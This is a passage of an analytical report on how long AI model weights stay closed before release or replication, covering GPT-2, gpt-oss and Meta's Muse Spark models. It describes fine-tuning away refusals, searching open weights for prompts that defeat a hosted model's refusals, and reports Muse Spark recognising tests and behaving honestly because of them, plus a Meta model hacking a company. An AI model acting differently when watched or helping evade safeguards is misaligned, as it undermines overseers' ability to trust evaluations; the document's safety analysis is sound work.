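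In February 2019, OpenAI published a much smaller version of GPT-2 and said it would discuss its release strategy again in six months. It did not promise to release the full model later. MIT Technology Review recounts that in May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, in which it would publish larger and larger versions while studying the effects of each.

| Parameters | Share of full size | Weights published |
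|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 8% | 14 February 2019 |
| 355 million | 23% | May 2019 |
| 774 million | 50% | 20 August 2019 |
| 1.5 billion | 100% | 5 November 2019 |

OpenAI's early posts list the first three GPT-2 models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. OpenAI later revised these counts, but the models are the same.

The full model stayed closed for 264 days after its announcement. A stricter count gives about six months, starting in May, when OpenAI began sharing the two largest versions with partners in AI and security research. Until then, OpenAI used the full model internally, although the whole field knew about it.

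OpenAI shared the full GPT-2 with partners in a gated release, like those of Stable Diffusion and LLaMA, but no leak of it is known. It had far fewer recipients than those models. In August OpenAI named four partner institutions: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. If ten people at each institution could copy the file, and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking it, as assumed for the earlier cases, the chance of a leak would be about 4%, compared with 98% for LLaMA's 4,000 recipients.

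### Outsiders built their own version first

By 20 August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its six-month review. Several developers had followed OpenAI's example and held back their larger models. Hugging Face decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model, and the startup AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

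Two days later, a team at Brown University published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter replica. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that training used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They added that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had reproduced many of OpenAI's results.

GPT-2 had learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenAI had not released this data, so the team used a description of it to collect a similar set. The team adapted its training code from Grover, a comparable model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. The replica predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most standard tests.

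Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and that GPT-2 was not hard to replicate. Since many others could also replicate it, they argued, withholding their own model would protect nobody, while publishing it would help people building detectors for machine-written text. The claim that withholding would protect nobody is convincing for organisations with $50,000 and some technical skill. A spammer without either was still better off waiting for somebody to publish the weights, as the Brown team then did.

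Coordination was also less consistent than OpenAI's review suggests. The team tried several times to ask GPT-2's developers about the model and its evaluation but could not reach them. Voluntary restraint by most developers was not enough, because one group that disagreed could supply everyone else.

With the replica, people had a comparable model after 189 days, 75 days before OpenAI published its own, so withholding GPT-2 could no longer do much to limit what they could generate. GPT-2 itself was still closed. The replica had different weights, trained on different data, and only OpenAI and its partners could examine the original.

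### What OpenAI said it had learned

OpenAI completed the staged release on 5 November by publishing the full model, saying that the weights would help people detect GPT-2's output and that other developers would have a complete example to learn from. The Next Web's headline that day, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), was less cautious than OpenAI's own statements in February.

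Its partners had found that people believed much of what GPT-2 wrote. In one Cornell experiment, 72% of a group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had selected the best samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. In another survey, Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model on a ten-point scale, with these results in OpenAI's release post:

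| Model | Credibility score | Increase over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model, which was reasonable because anyone could already use the 774-million-parameter version. But comparing each model only with the previous one can justify a series of releases whose combined effect nobody would have approved at the start. The total increase from the 355-million version was 0.84 points, most of which came in August. OpenAI's researchers raised the same problem about gpt-oss six years later.

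The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideology. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but judged this too inaccurate to use alone. For example, if 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website were machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds of text would flag 95 of them, but also 495 of the 9,900 human posts. More than four in five flagged posts would therefore be human-written. OpenAI had suggested in August that a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, which in this example would mean flagging about 100 machine-written posts and 10 human ones.

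OpenAI also reported seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no actual cases. The smaller versions had been public for months, so this is some evidence that they were not very useful to criminals. It is weaker evidence about the full model, which had been available only to partners, although an equivalent model from Brown had been available for 75 days. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

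It is hard to say how much the delay achieved. It gave OpenAI and its partners time to study persuasion and detection before the full release, and it started a years-long discussion about publication. Solaiman notes that staged releases still have no standard length and that serious research on social effects can take weeks to years. The nine months allowed useful experiments on GPT-2 but were too short to build a reliable detector.

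### Nearly six years without open language models

OpenAI published no more language-model weights until 5 August 2025, five years and nine months later. GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out during those years and are still closed. OpenAI did release the weights of other kinds of model in that period, including CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, and Whisper, which transcribes speech.

On 1 October 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board about open-source strategy. He wanted to create and release a model with roughly GPT-3's ability that could run on consumer hardware, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion openly less than six weeks earlier. The email became public in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison (2026) reproduces part of it.

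Altman expected such a release to discourage others from publishing models of similar power and to make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". A startup would have trouble raising money to train a model that customers could already get for free. OpenAI could give away a model at GPT-3's level and still charge for access to its stronger models.

Discouraging other releases might also have served safety, if OpenAI expected to be more careful than its competitors, but the remark about funding is plainly commercial. An open release can therefore help keep competitors out. This matters when judging how long a company will keep its models closed, because it may open one in response to a rival's upcoming open release, whether or not its safety research is finished.

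Other executives were also uneasy about this. In *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Heath quotes 2022 text messages between Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mira Murati, another senior executive. Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Murati wanted to get OpenAI's technology to the growing group of developers, partly to preserve its lead and reduce competition, but objected to rushing something out within weeks because of a rumour about Stability. These are brief extracts from documents disclosed in a lawsuit, so they are better evidence that the leaders discussed competition than of how much it influenced the final decision.

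OpenAI did not release the model Altman described. Five months after the email, LLaMA leaked, and people were soon using their own computers to run a model that beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Even if OpenAI had gone ahead with the release, GPT-3 itself would probably have stayed closed. Its 175 billion parameters take up 350 GB at 16 bits each, far too much for consumer hardware. So OpenAI would have had to train a smaller model of similar ability, which is close to what it did in 2025 with gpt-oss.

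### The delayed release of gpt-oss

In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1, Altman told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing course was not its highest priority. On 31 March he announced on X that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months, and promised extra safety work because people would modify the model.

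OpenAI postponed the release twice. On 10 June Altman moved it from early to late summer, saying the research team had done something unexpected that was worth waiting for. He did not say what it was. On 11 July, a week before the new planned date, he delayed it again without setting another. He said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that it could not take the weights back once they were out.

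Technical details leaked online a few days before the gpt-oss release. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) includes a demonstration in which a user asks the model to look up its own design in the leaks. After 28 searches, it finds an article correctly describing 36 layers with 128 experts each, four of them active for any token. A competitor could learn something from these specifications, but nobody could have used them to run the model, because they did not include the weights.

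OpenAI published both models on 5 August 2025, 127 days after Altman's announcement, under the Apache 2.0 licence that xAI had used for Grok-1. Like Grok-1, they are mixture-of-experts models, but they use much less of the network for each token.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 117 billion | 21 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
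| Memory needed | 80 GB | 16 GB |

OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights in a 4-bit format. By the formula used earlier, the larger model would need 234 GB at 16 bits but about 59 GB at 4, which is why it fits on one data-centre GPU. Grok-1, with nearly three times as many parameters, needed eight GPUs. The smaller gpt-oss model could run on a good personal computer.

OpenAI described the larger model as close to o4-mini, a small reasoning model it had launched on 16 April 2025 through ChatGPT and its API. The gpt-oss scores below come from *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and are for the highest reasoning setting. OpenAI published the o4-mini scores when it launched that model.

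| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 92.5% | 91.7% | 92.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 80.1% | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.9% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 62.4% | 60.7% | 68.1% |

The larger gpt-oss model is about level with o4-mini on the first three tests, which were run without tools. It is nearly six points behind on repairing software, so "near-parity" fairly describes its results on exam questions but slightly overstates its performance in practical programming. The smaller model does almost as well as the larger one at maths and programming but much worse on science questions, perhaps because it can store fewer facts.

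gpt-oss probably had a short gated release of its own. Before the launch, OpenAI worked with AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the software company Snowflake on uses that included running the models on their own premises. OpenAI has not said when these partners first received the weights. But it never offered gpt-oss to the public as a closed product, and it had announced from the start that the weights would be open.

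### Testing the worst case before release

Before OpenAI decided whether to publish gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company fine-tuned it as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, biology and cybersecurity. They reported the test results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They took this approach because the usual test, which measures how often an open model refuses harmful requests, reveals little about what happens after someone removes the refusals, as was easy to do with earlier open models.

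OpenAI imagined an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch, since an attacker who could do that would not need gpt-oss.

OpenAI mainly wanted to know whether the altered model would reach the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks. In biology, a model is at that level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3, its larger closed reasoning model, to be below High, so a weaker model should be too. OpenAI also wanted to know how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already do with other open models.

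| Tests | Compared with | Result for fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | o3 | One point higher on one, lower on the other three |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | o3 | About equal on average |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access | About 3 to 5 points higher |
| Cybersecurity tests | o3 | No better on any |

On three of OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model matched or slightly beat the best of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and it was clearly ahead on the fourth. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

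Fine-tuning did little to improve the model's cybersecurity skills. Its score on professional-level security puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the multi-step attacks on simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker on a live system couldn't fail that often without being noticed. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, rather than a lack of security knowledge.

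OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. The study, which contributed to the decision to publish, found that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available from open models but would not advance them substantially.

OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other open models in the comparison for harm, so their scores understate what an attacker could get from them. The table therefore probably overstates both the advantage of gpt-oss and the added risk of releasing it.

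Wallace and colleagues' estimate of gpt-oss's own limits is less secure. They acknowledge that their training sets were small, that they used simple tools, and that an attacker might get further with methods they did not try. Many of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some had margins of error of several percentage points. Scoring about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests leaves little safety margin if a better-equipped attacker could add a few points. O3 was also no longer OpenAI's most worrying model, because on 17 July, 19 days before gpt-oss's release, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High capability in biology.

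Considering only how much danger a new model adds has the same drawback as comparing each version of GPT-2 only with the one before. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of such releases could bring open models to a high or critical level of danger without any single large step. They recommended judging absolute danger as well, and expected that even small open models might reach the high level if progress continued at the same pace.

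### The outside review

OpenAI asked three independent expert groups to review its method. One was METR, an organisation that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI models. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group.

METR's account, published in October, shows how limited its task was. OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they concerned additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This ruled out, for example, a test that needed two months of laboratory work. METR's task was also to review the method and results, not to decide whether the release was wise.

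The time limit is a more serious weakness here than it would be for a closed model, because attackers could keep trying new methods for years on weights that OpenAI could not change. But a developer has to stop testing at some point, and OpenAI had already postponed the release for safety work.

OpenAI said it had adopted many of the reviewers' recommendations, and an appendix to its model card lists those it adopted and those it rejected. This lets outsiders check its choices, which they cannot do for the Grok releases because xAI mentions no such tests on its release pages. OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems in gpt-oss after the release, although by then it could use the findings only to improve later models.

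### Opening an equivalent

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, a model near o4-mini's level, 111 days after launching o4-mini. Because gpt-oss is a separate model with its own weights, its release did not end the closed period of o4-mini or any other earlier model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on text only, whereas o4-mini can also work with images. OpenAI also filtered hazardous material out of the gpt-oss training set and roughly halved several of its biology sources, which it had not done for o4-mini.

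As with Grok-1's base model, gpt-oss is less useful than o4-mini's own weights would be to people who want to study o4-mini or find prompts that defeat its refusals. Prompts that work on gpt-oss may also work on o4-mini, since OpenAI trained both with similar methods, but an attacker still has to try them through the API, where OpenAI can notice.

The difference matters much less to someone who only wants the ability. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models and found that gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology questions, despite the filtering. A person who wanted that level of help no longer had to use a service that OpenAI could monitor.

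| Model | Weights public after | Comparable open weights after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 264 days | 189 days (Brown University's replica) |
| o4-mini | Still closed after 598 days | 111 days (gpt-oss-120b) |

The figures in the last column are upper limits, because another developer might have published something comparable sooner. An outside group released an equivalent of GPT-2 against OpenAI's wishes, while OpenAI itself released the equivalent of o4-mini. After August 2025, a regulator could still rely on OpenAI to monitor or withdraw o4-mini, but doing so would not keep the model's abilities from people OpenAI would have refused to serve.

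Building a new model for open release gives the developer more control than opening an old one. OpenAI could filter the training data for that purpose, choose a size that suited ordinary hardware, and keep the details of its commercial models private. xAI had to publish a model it had built for its own service or go back to an earlier checkpoint, as it did with Grok-1.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two fine-tuned versions of the gpt-oss models that sort text according to a policy the user writes. It does not seem to have released the weights of any of its main commercial models since. OpenAI's announcement list, *Release*, includes several new GPT models between 9 July and 4 November 2026, none of them open-weight.

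By 2026, at least one person at OpenAI publicly doubted open weights. In July of that year the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was competitive with the best American models. Dellinger (2026) reports in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* that Dean Ball, OpenAI's recently hired "Head of Strategic Futures", responded by calling the open approach a risk that makes AI "ungovernable". Ball added that he might accept open weights at Kimi K3's level of added risk, but was surprised that the Chinese government did. He made these comments on X, not as a statement of company policy. OpenAI had argued for gpt-oss partly by comparing it with Chinese open models, which had far surpassed it by 2026.

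## Meta's Muse Spark, 2026: opened ten weeks after a closed launch

In 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a hosted service and published the weights of a version of it 71 days later. Meta had announced the plan in advance, and it gave the open version extra safety training and a new safety assessment. OpenAI, by contrast, built gpt-oss for open release and kept the weights of its products private.

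### The sequence of releases

Meta launched the first Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, after nine months of work by a team under Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years, but it kept Muse Spark's weights private. The model ran in the Meta AI app and website, and a few partners could try it through an API. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this limited access made Muse Spark even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

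Meta was already considering an open release. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that the company planned to release a version of Muse Spark under an open-source licence. Fortune reports only that Meta hoped to open future versions. In May, Wang said the model was not suitable for open release.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed, in Meta's own products |
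| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, through an API |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed, alongside a programming tool |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open weights |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open weights |

On 10 August, Meta promised to open the weights of "a version of" Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in early September Meta still planned to publish version 1.2 and had not decided about 1.3. Meta kept its promise 66 days after making it, which xAI failed to do with Grok 3.

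The 71 days run from the launch of version 1.2. Counting from the launch of the first Muse Spark gives 190 days, but that would treat several models as one. Meta has not published the weights of the April model or version 1.1, so both are still closed.

A regulator following the news would have known from launch day that Meta might open some version of Muse Spark, and would have learned which version about nine weeks before the weights were released. That is much more notice than the six days Musk gave for Grok-1, and enough time to ask Meta for a new assessment.

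### Muse Glimmer as a partial opening

Meta published Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model, five days after launching Muse Spark 1.2. It has 30 billion parameters and a component for processing images, according to the model card reproduced in arpecious's *Optime-30B*. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 15 GB, so it can run on a good laptop.

Meta made Glimmer by distilling Muse Spark. Distillation can transfer a good deal of skill without transferring any weights. It works best for abilities that show up clearly in the larger model's answers and that the smaller model has the capacity to learn.

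Glimmer's intended uses give a rough idea of what Meta tried to carry over. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists them as programming, multi-step planning, using other software, recovering from failures, and reasoning about screenshots, charts and documents. An AI agent needs these skills to carry out a task on somebody's computer. Meta presents Glimmer as a model for local agents, which can manage a person's schedule and files without sending them to a company's servers.

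That list omits audio and video, although Mixpeek, a software vendor, says Muse Spark accepts both. Glimmer has probably also lost much of Muse Spark Open's factual knowledge, because the larger model has 27 times as many parameters to store it in. The smaller gpt-oss model likewise fell furthest behind the larger one on science questions.

It is less clear how close Glimmer comes to Muse Spark on the skills that did carry over. Meta called it "one of the highest-performing models of its size", which compares it with other small models. An agent that usually completes short tasks may still fail on long ones, because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 10 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. At 97% per step, the figures are 74% and 5%. A small loss of accuracy in distillation can therefore make a model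 much worse at the work for which Meta advertised Muse Spark.

Like gpt-oss, Glimmer has its own weights, so its release did not end the closed period of any earlier model. But it did put some of Muse Spark's abilities beyond Meta's control. Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence does not ban using the model to train others, and NVIDIA lists generating training data among the model's uses. A developer can therefore distil Glimmer in turn and pass on some of what Glimmer learned from Muse Spark.

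### What it takes to run Muse Spark Open

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token. That is about 5%, compared with a quarter for Grok-1. The model can handle a million tokens at a time.

The formula used for the earlier models gives the memory it needs:

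| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | 80 GB GPUs needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,632 GB | 21 |
| 8 | 816 GB | 11 |
| 4 | 408 GB | 6 |

Meta advertised a cheaper way to run the model, using two of Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio desktop computers. Each can have up to 512 GB of memory available to its graphics processor, so a pair can have up to 1,024 GB. That is enough to hold the model's weights at 8 bits each, with about 200 GB left for working data, but not at 16 bits each.

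The small active share makes this practical. To produce each token, the computers must read the active weights from memory, about 42 GB at 8 bits per weight. At the reading speed Meta gives, 1.2 TB per second, this takes about 0.035 seconds. If the two machines work one after the other, they can produce at most about 29 tokens per second, faster than most people read. A model that used all 816 billion weights for each token would need about 0.7 seconds per token, too slow for an agent that writes thousands of tokens to finish a task.

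Outsiders also made smaller copies. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* includes a version at about 4 bits per weight, which might just fit on one of these Macs. The equipment is still expensive, and most people will probably use the model through a hosting company. Meta named seven that offered it on release day. Hosting companies can screen requests and close accounts, so the model's size gives them, rather than Meta, some practical control over its use. Someone determined to avoid these controls can buy or rent the hardware.

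The Muse Model License is more restrictive than Glimmer's licence. Meta says it has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. A revenue limit on hosting keeps large cloud companies from selling the model without an agreement with Meta. Llama 2's licence had a similar purpose but set its limit by monthly users.

### How capable it was

Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model. If Meta had thought it was also ahead of every Chinese model, it would presumably have said so. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had been competitive with the best American models, open or closed.

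Six weeks earlier, Wang had made a stronger claim about the closed Muse Spark 1.3, saying it was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, better at programming than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and ahead of any Chinese model then available. Constantin cautions that such comparisons are hard to check, because developers can tune a model to do well on known tests. Muse Spark Open has the same base model as 1.3 but different later training, so Wang's claim may not apply to it.

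Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, describes Meta's closed Muse Wonder as more advanced than Muse Spark Open, although Meta had given no performance data for Muse Wonder.

The release was therefore probably less risky than the model's size suggests. People could already use hosted models that were at least as good, including Muse Spark 1.3, or alter the weights of strong Chinese models. But a model that is unremarkable overall may still be unusually good at something dangerous.

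### A variant of the model Meta serves

The published weights differ slightly from those behind the API. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by a team at Meta, explains that the open version has additional safety training, meant to make the model resist misuse when it runs "without system guardrails". Mixpeek also states that the API model's weights are not public.

Strictly speaking, the served version of Muse Spark 1.2 was still closed on 5 December, 122 days after its launch. For most purposes 71 days is the better figure, because someone who downloads Muse Spark Open gets a tuned assistant with roughly the abilities of the hosted one, whereas people who downloaded Grok-1 got only a base model. The extra training may have made the open version refuse some harmless requests or changed its answers in other ways. As long as Meta keeps serving version 1.2, outsiders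 can check for such differences by giving both models the same prompts, which is no longer possible for miqu and Mistral Medium.

The open weights share a base model with Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had not announced any decision to open when it published them. An attacker can use the open weights to search in private for prompts that defeat the model's refusals, then try the best ones on the hosted 1.3. Many will fail because the two models had different safety training.

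When Meta launched the first Muse Spark, it said the model refused to help with biological and chemical weapons because of filtered training data, safety training and system-level guardrails. Some of these protections hold up better than others once the weights are public.

| Protection | Hosted Muse Spark | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | Works | Still works, unless someone trains the model on such material |
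| Training the model to refuse | Works, though clever prompts may defeat it | Stronger at first, but the user can remove it |
| Guardrails outside the model | Meta runs them | Only if the user or hosting company adds them |
| Monitoring and closing accounts | Meta or its partner can do this | Only hosting companies can, for their own customers |

Removing the refusals is harder with a model this large. At the 16 bytes per parameter assumed for Grok-1, ordinary fine-tuning would take about 13,000 GB of memory, or 164 GPUs with 80 GB each. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need far fewer GPUs. PyTorch announced that TorchTitan, Meta's fine-tuning software, supported the model from the first day. Developers need such software to adapt the model to their own work, but people can also use it to train away the refusals.

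### Two kinds of safety assessment

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* assesses the first Muse Spark as part of Meta's own service. It covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, meaning the risk that people can no longer direct or stop the model. It also covers how Meta secured the weights, which the 2023 leak of LLaMA had shown to be necessary. Meta tested the model before and after applying protections and judged the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI.

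In June, Meta released another version, Muse Spark Contemplating, after finding that the protections already in place were adequate. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) again approves release "within Meta AI". Neither approval could simply be extended to weights running on someone else's computer, where some of those protections would be missing.

By July the protections had become more important. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) could not rule out that the unprotected model was high risk in the chemical and biological area and in cybersecurity. Meta released the model because several layers of protection brought the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower". If version 1.2 was at least as capable, as seems likely, an open release required Meta to show that the risk would stay acceptable without the guardrails on its servers.

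Meta answered in October that Muse Spark Open had received additional safety training and "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It published detailed results in a model card, promised a full evaluation report soon, and reported strong safeguards in every risk category it had measured.

Strong safeguards help in ordinary use, since most people will run the model unmodified. They are weaker evidence about what an attacker could do by fine-tuning it. In its announcement, Meta does not mention a worst-case fine-tuning test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. If Meta ran one, its result would be the most important to publish, because it would show what someone can get from the weights after removing the refusals.

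The timing of the full report is also a problem. If a report on a hosted model comes out after launch, the developer can still add a filter or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, outside experts who find a flaw in the assessment can only influence the next release. Meta had spent 71 days moving from closed to open, and two more weeks for outside review would have added little delay.

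Meta judged the earlier versions under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and Muse Spark Open under what it called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The new name may cover the same thresholds or revised ones, so the assessments are hard to compare directly.

Outside tests of the first Muse Spark, from April, give only limited reassurance about the open version released in August, because the results may be badly out of date. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model reliably solved simple security problems and solved four of six hard ones at least once, but could not complete a full multi-step attack. This matched Meta's own view in the spring, but by July Meta could no longer rule out that version 1.1 posed a high cybersecurity risk.

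Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tested a version of Muse Spark from shortly before the April launch. The model recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had seen, and it sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because of the test. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use if the model recognises the test.

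Critics had meanwhile attacked Meta's general approach to safety. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that Zuckerberg's essay defending wide access appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, accused Zuckerberg of offering a false choice between AI controlled by a few companies and AI that Meta distributes to everyone, when governments could also regulate high-risk uses, require independent audits and hold companies liable for harm.

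Axios reports that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for model releases and review whether each release met them. The board could be a useful outside check if it has enough expertise and time to question Meta's tests. But Meta does not mention the board in its announcement of Muse Spark Open, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the board reviewed the release. For gpt-oss, outsiders could read METR's recommendations and see which ones OpenAI had rejected.

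### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Zuckerberg set out his reasons in *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August, the day Meta released Glimmer. He argues that the main danger is a small group controlling the most powerful AI, and that people have historically been safer when power was balanced than when they hoped an absolute power would be kind. He also argues that people disagree about what makes a good life, so each person should be able to direct the technology to their own ends.

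This is a serious argument, but it supports wide access more directly than open weights. A company can offer a cheap API to billions of people and still refuse those who want to build a weapon. Open weights let users keep their access even if the company changes its terms or withdraws the model, as xAI did with Grok 3, but they also give power to people who want to do harm. Whether open weights make everyone safer overall depends on whether defence keeps up with attack, which varies by area. Software companies can find and fix their flaws with the same model attackers use, but it is much less clear that wider access would help people defend themselves against a new pathogen.

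PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* reports that Zuckerberg proposed helping defenders by giving the government early access to the strongest models, along with engineers to find and fix security flaws, without slowing public release. The ten weeks in which Muse Spark 1.2 was closed could have served this purpose.

His other main reason was competition with China. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, quotes him as saying that restricting access to foreign open models would not work and that American ones should be the best in the world. He wanted the government to remove obstacles, including limits on training data. Wang later said he expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and considered that good. Wang's view makes sense if the aim is for the world to build on American technology rather than to keep that technology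 from China.

### Commercial reasons

Others thought Meta's business position explained more. Nolan suggests that Meta wanted to reassure investors and regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes the announcement as a new start for a struggling strategy. A company in second or third place gives up less by opening a model than the leader would, because fewer customers pay for its model.

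Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* points to demand from businesses. The cost of running AI models had surged, and large companies wanted more control over the models they used. With open weights, they can choose the cheapest host or run the model themselves. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it depends less on selling access to its models than OpenAI or Anthropic does. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counted 23 uses of the phrase "balance of power" in the letter.

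Meta also offers a discount on hosted use in exchange for training data. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* offers the same weights as the ordinary hosted version at a much lower price, 10 cents per million input tokens and 20 cents per million output tokens, and Meta may train its models on what customers send and receive. Tunguz's *The Ads Model Reimagines AI APIs* puts the discount at $1.24 per million tokens, so Meta gives up less than half a cent for a 3,000-token record of someone using the model. Tunguz argues that this trade solves the problem of paying for American open-source AI.

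The discount might help, but people who run the weights themselves send Meta no data. Businesses with confidential information have the strongest reasons to do so and are the least likely to accept the discount. The arrangement works only if enough other customers prefer a cheap hosted service to running an 816-billion-parameter model themselves, which is likely given the hardware required.

Meta released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, three days before Muse Spark Open and kept it closed. Kitson reports that Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Yet Zuckerberg had suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. By his argument about concentrated power, Meta should be most willing to share Wonder. The decision makes more sense as a commercial compromise in which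 Meta sells its best model and opens the older Muse Spark to win over developers.

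## Models whose weights have stayed closed

Meta opened Muse Spark 1.2 after ten weeks, but some of the best-known AI models have stayed closed for years. OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had no publicly known weight leak by 5 December 2026, and their developers had not published the weights. The same was true of the main commercial models that followed them. A list of leaks leaves out every model that never leaked, so someone who looked only at Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and miqu would conclude that closed releases usually end within weeks.

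| Model | First closed release | How people could use it at first | Days closed by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | API, for approved users | 2,368 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Paid ChatGPT, and an API with a waiting list | 1,362 |
| Claude | 14 March 2023 | Chat and API, on request | 1,362 |
| Gemini | 6 December 2023 | Google's Bard chatbot | 1,095 |

These dates are for the first model of each name. Later versions have their own weights, which have been closed for less time. The table leaves out separate open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma. It also leaves out Gemini Nano, a small model, because Google installs its weights on users' phones and in the Chrome browser and so does not have sole control of them.

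### Why nobody has leaked or opened them

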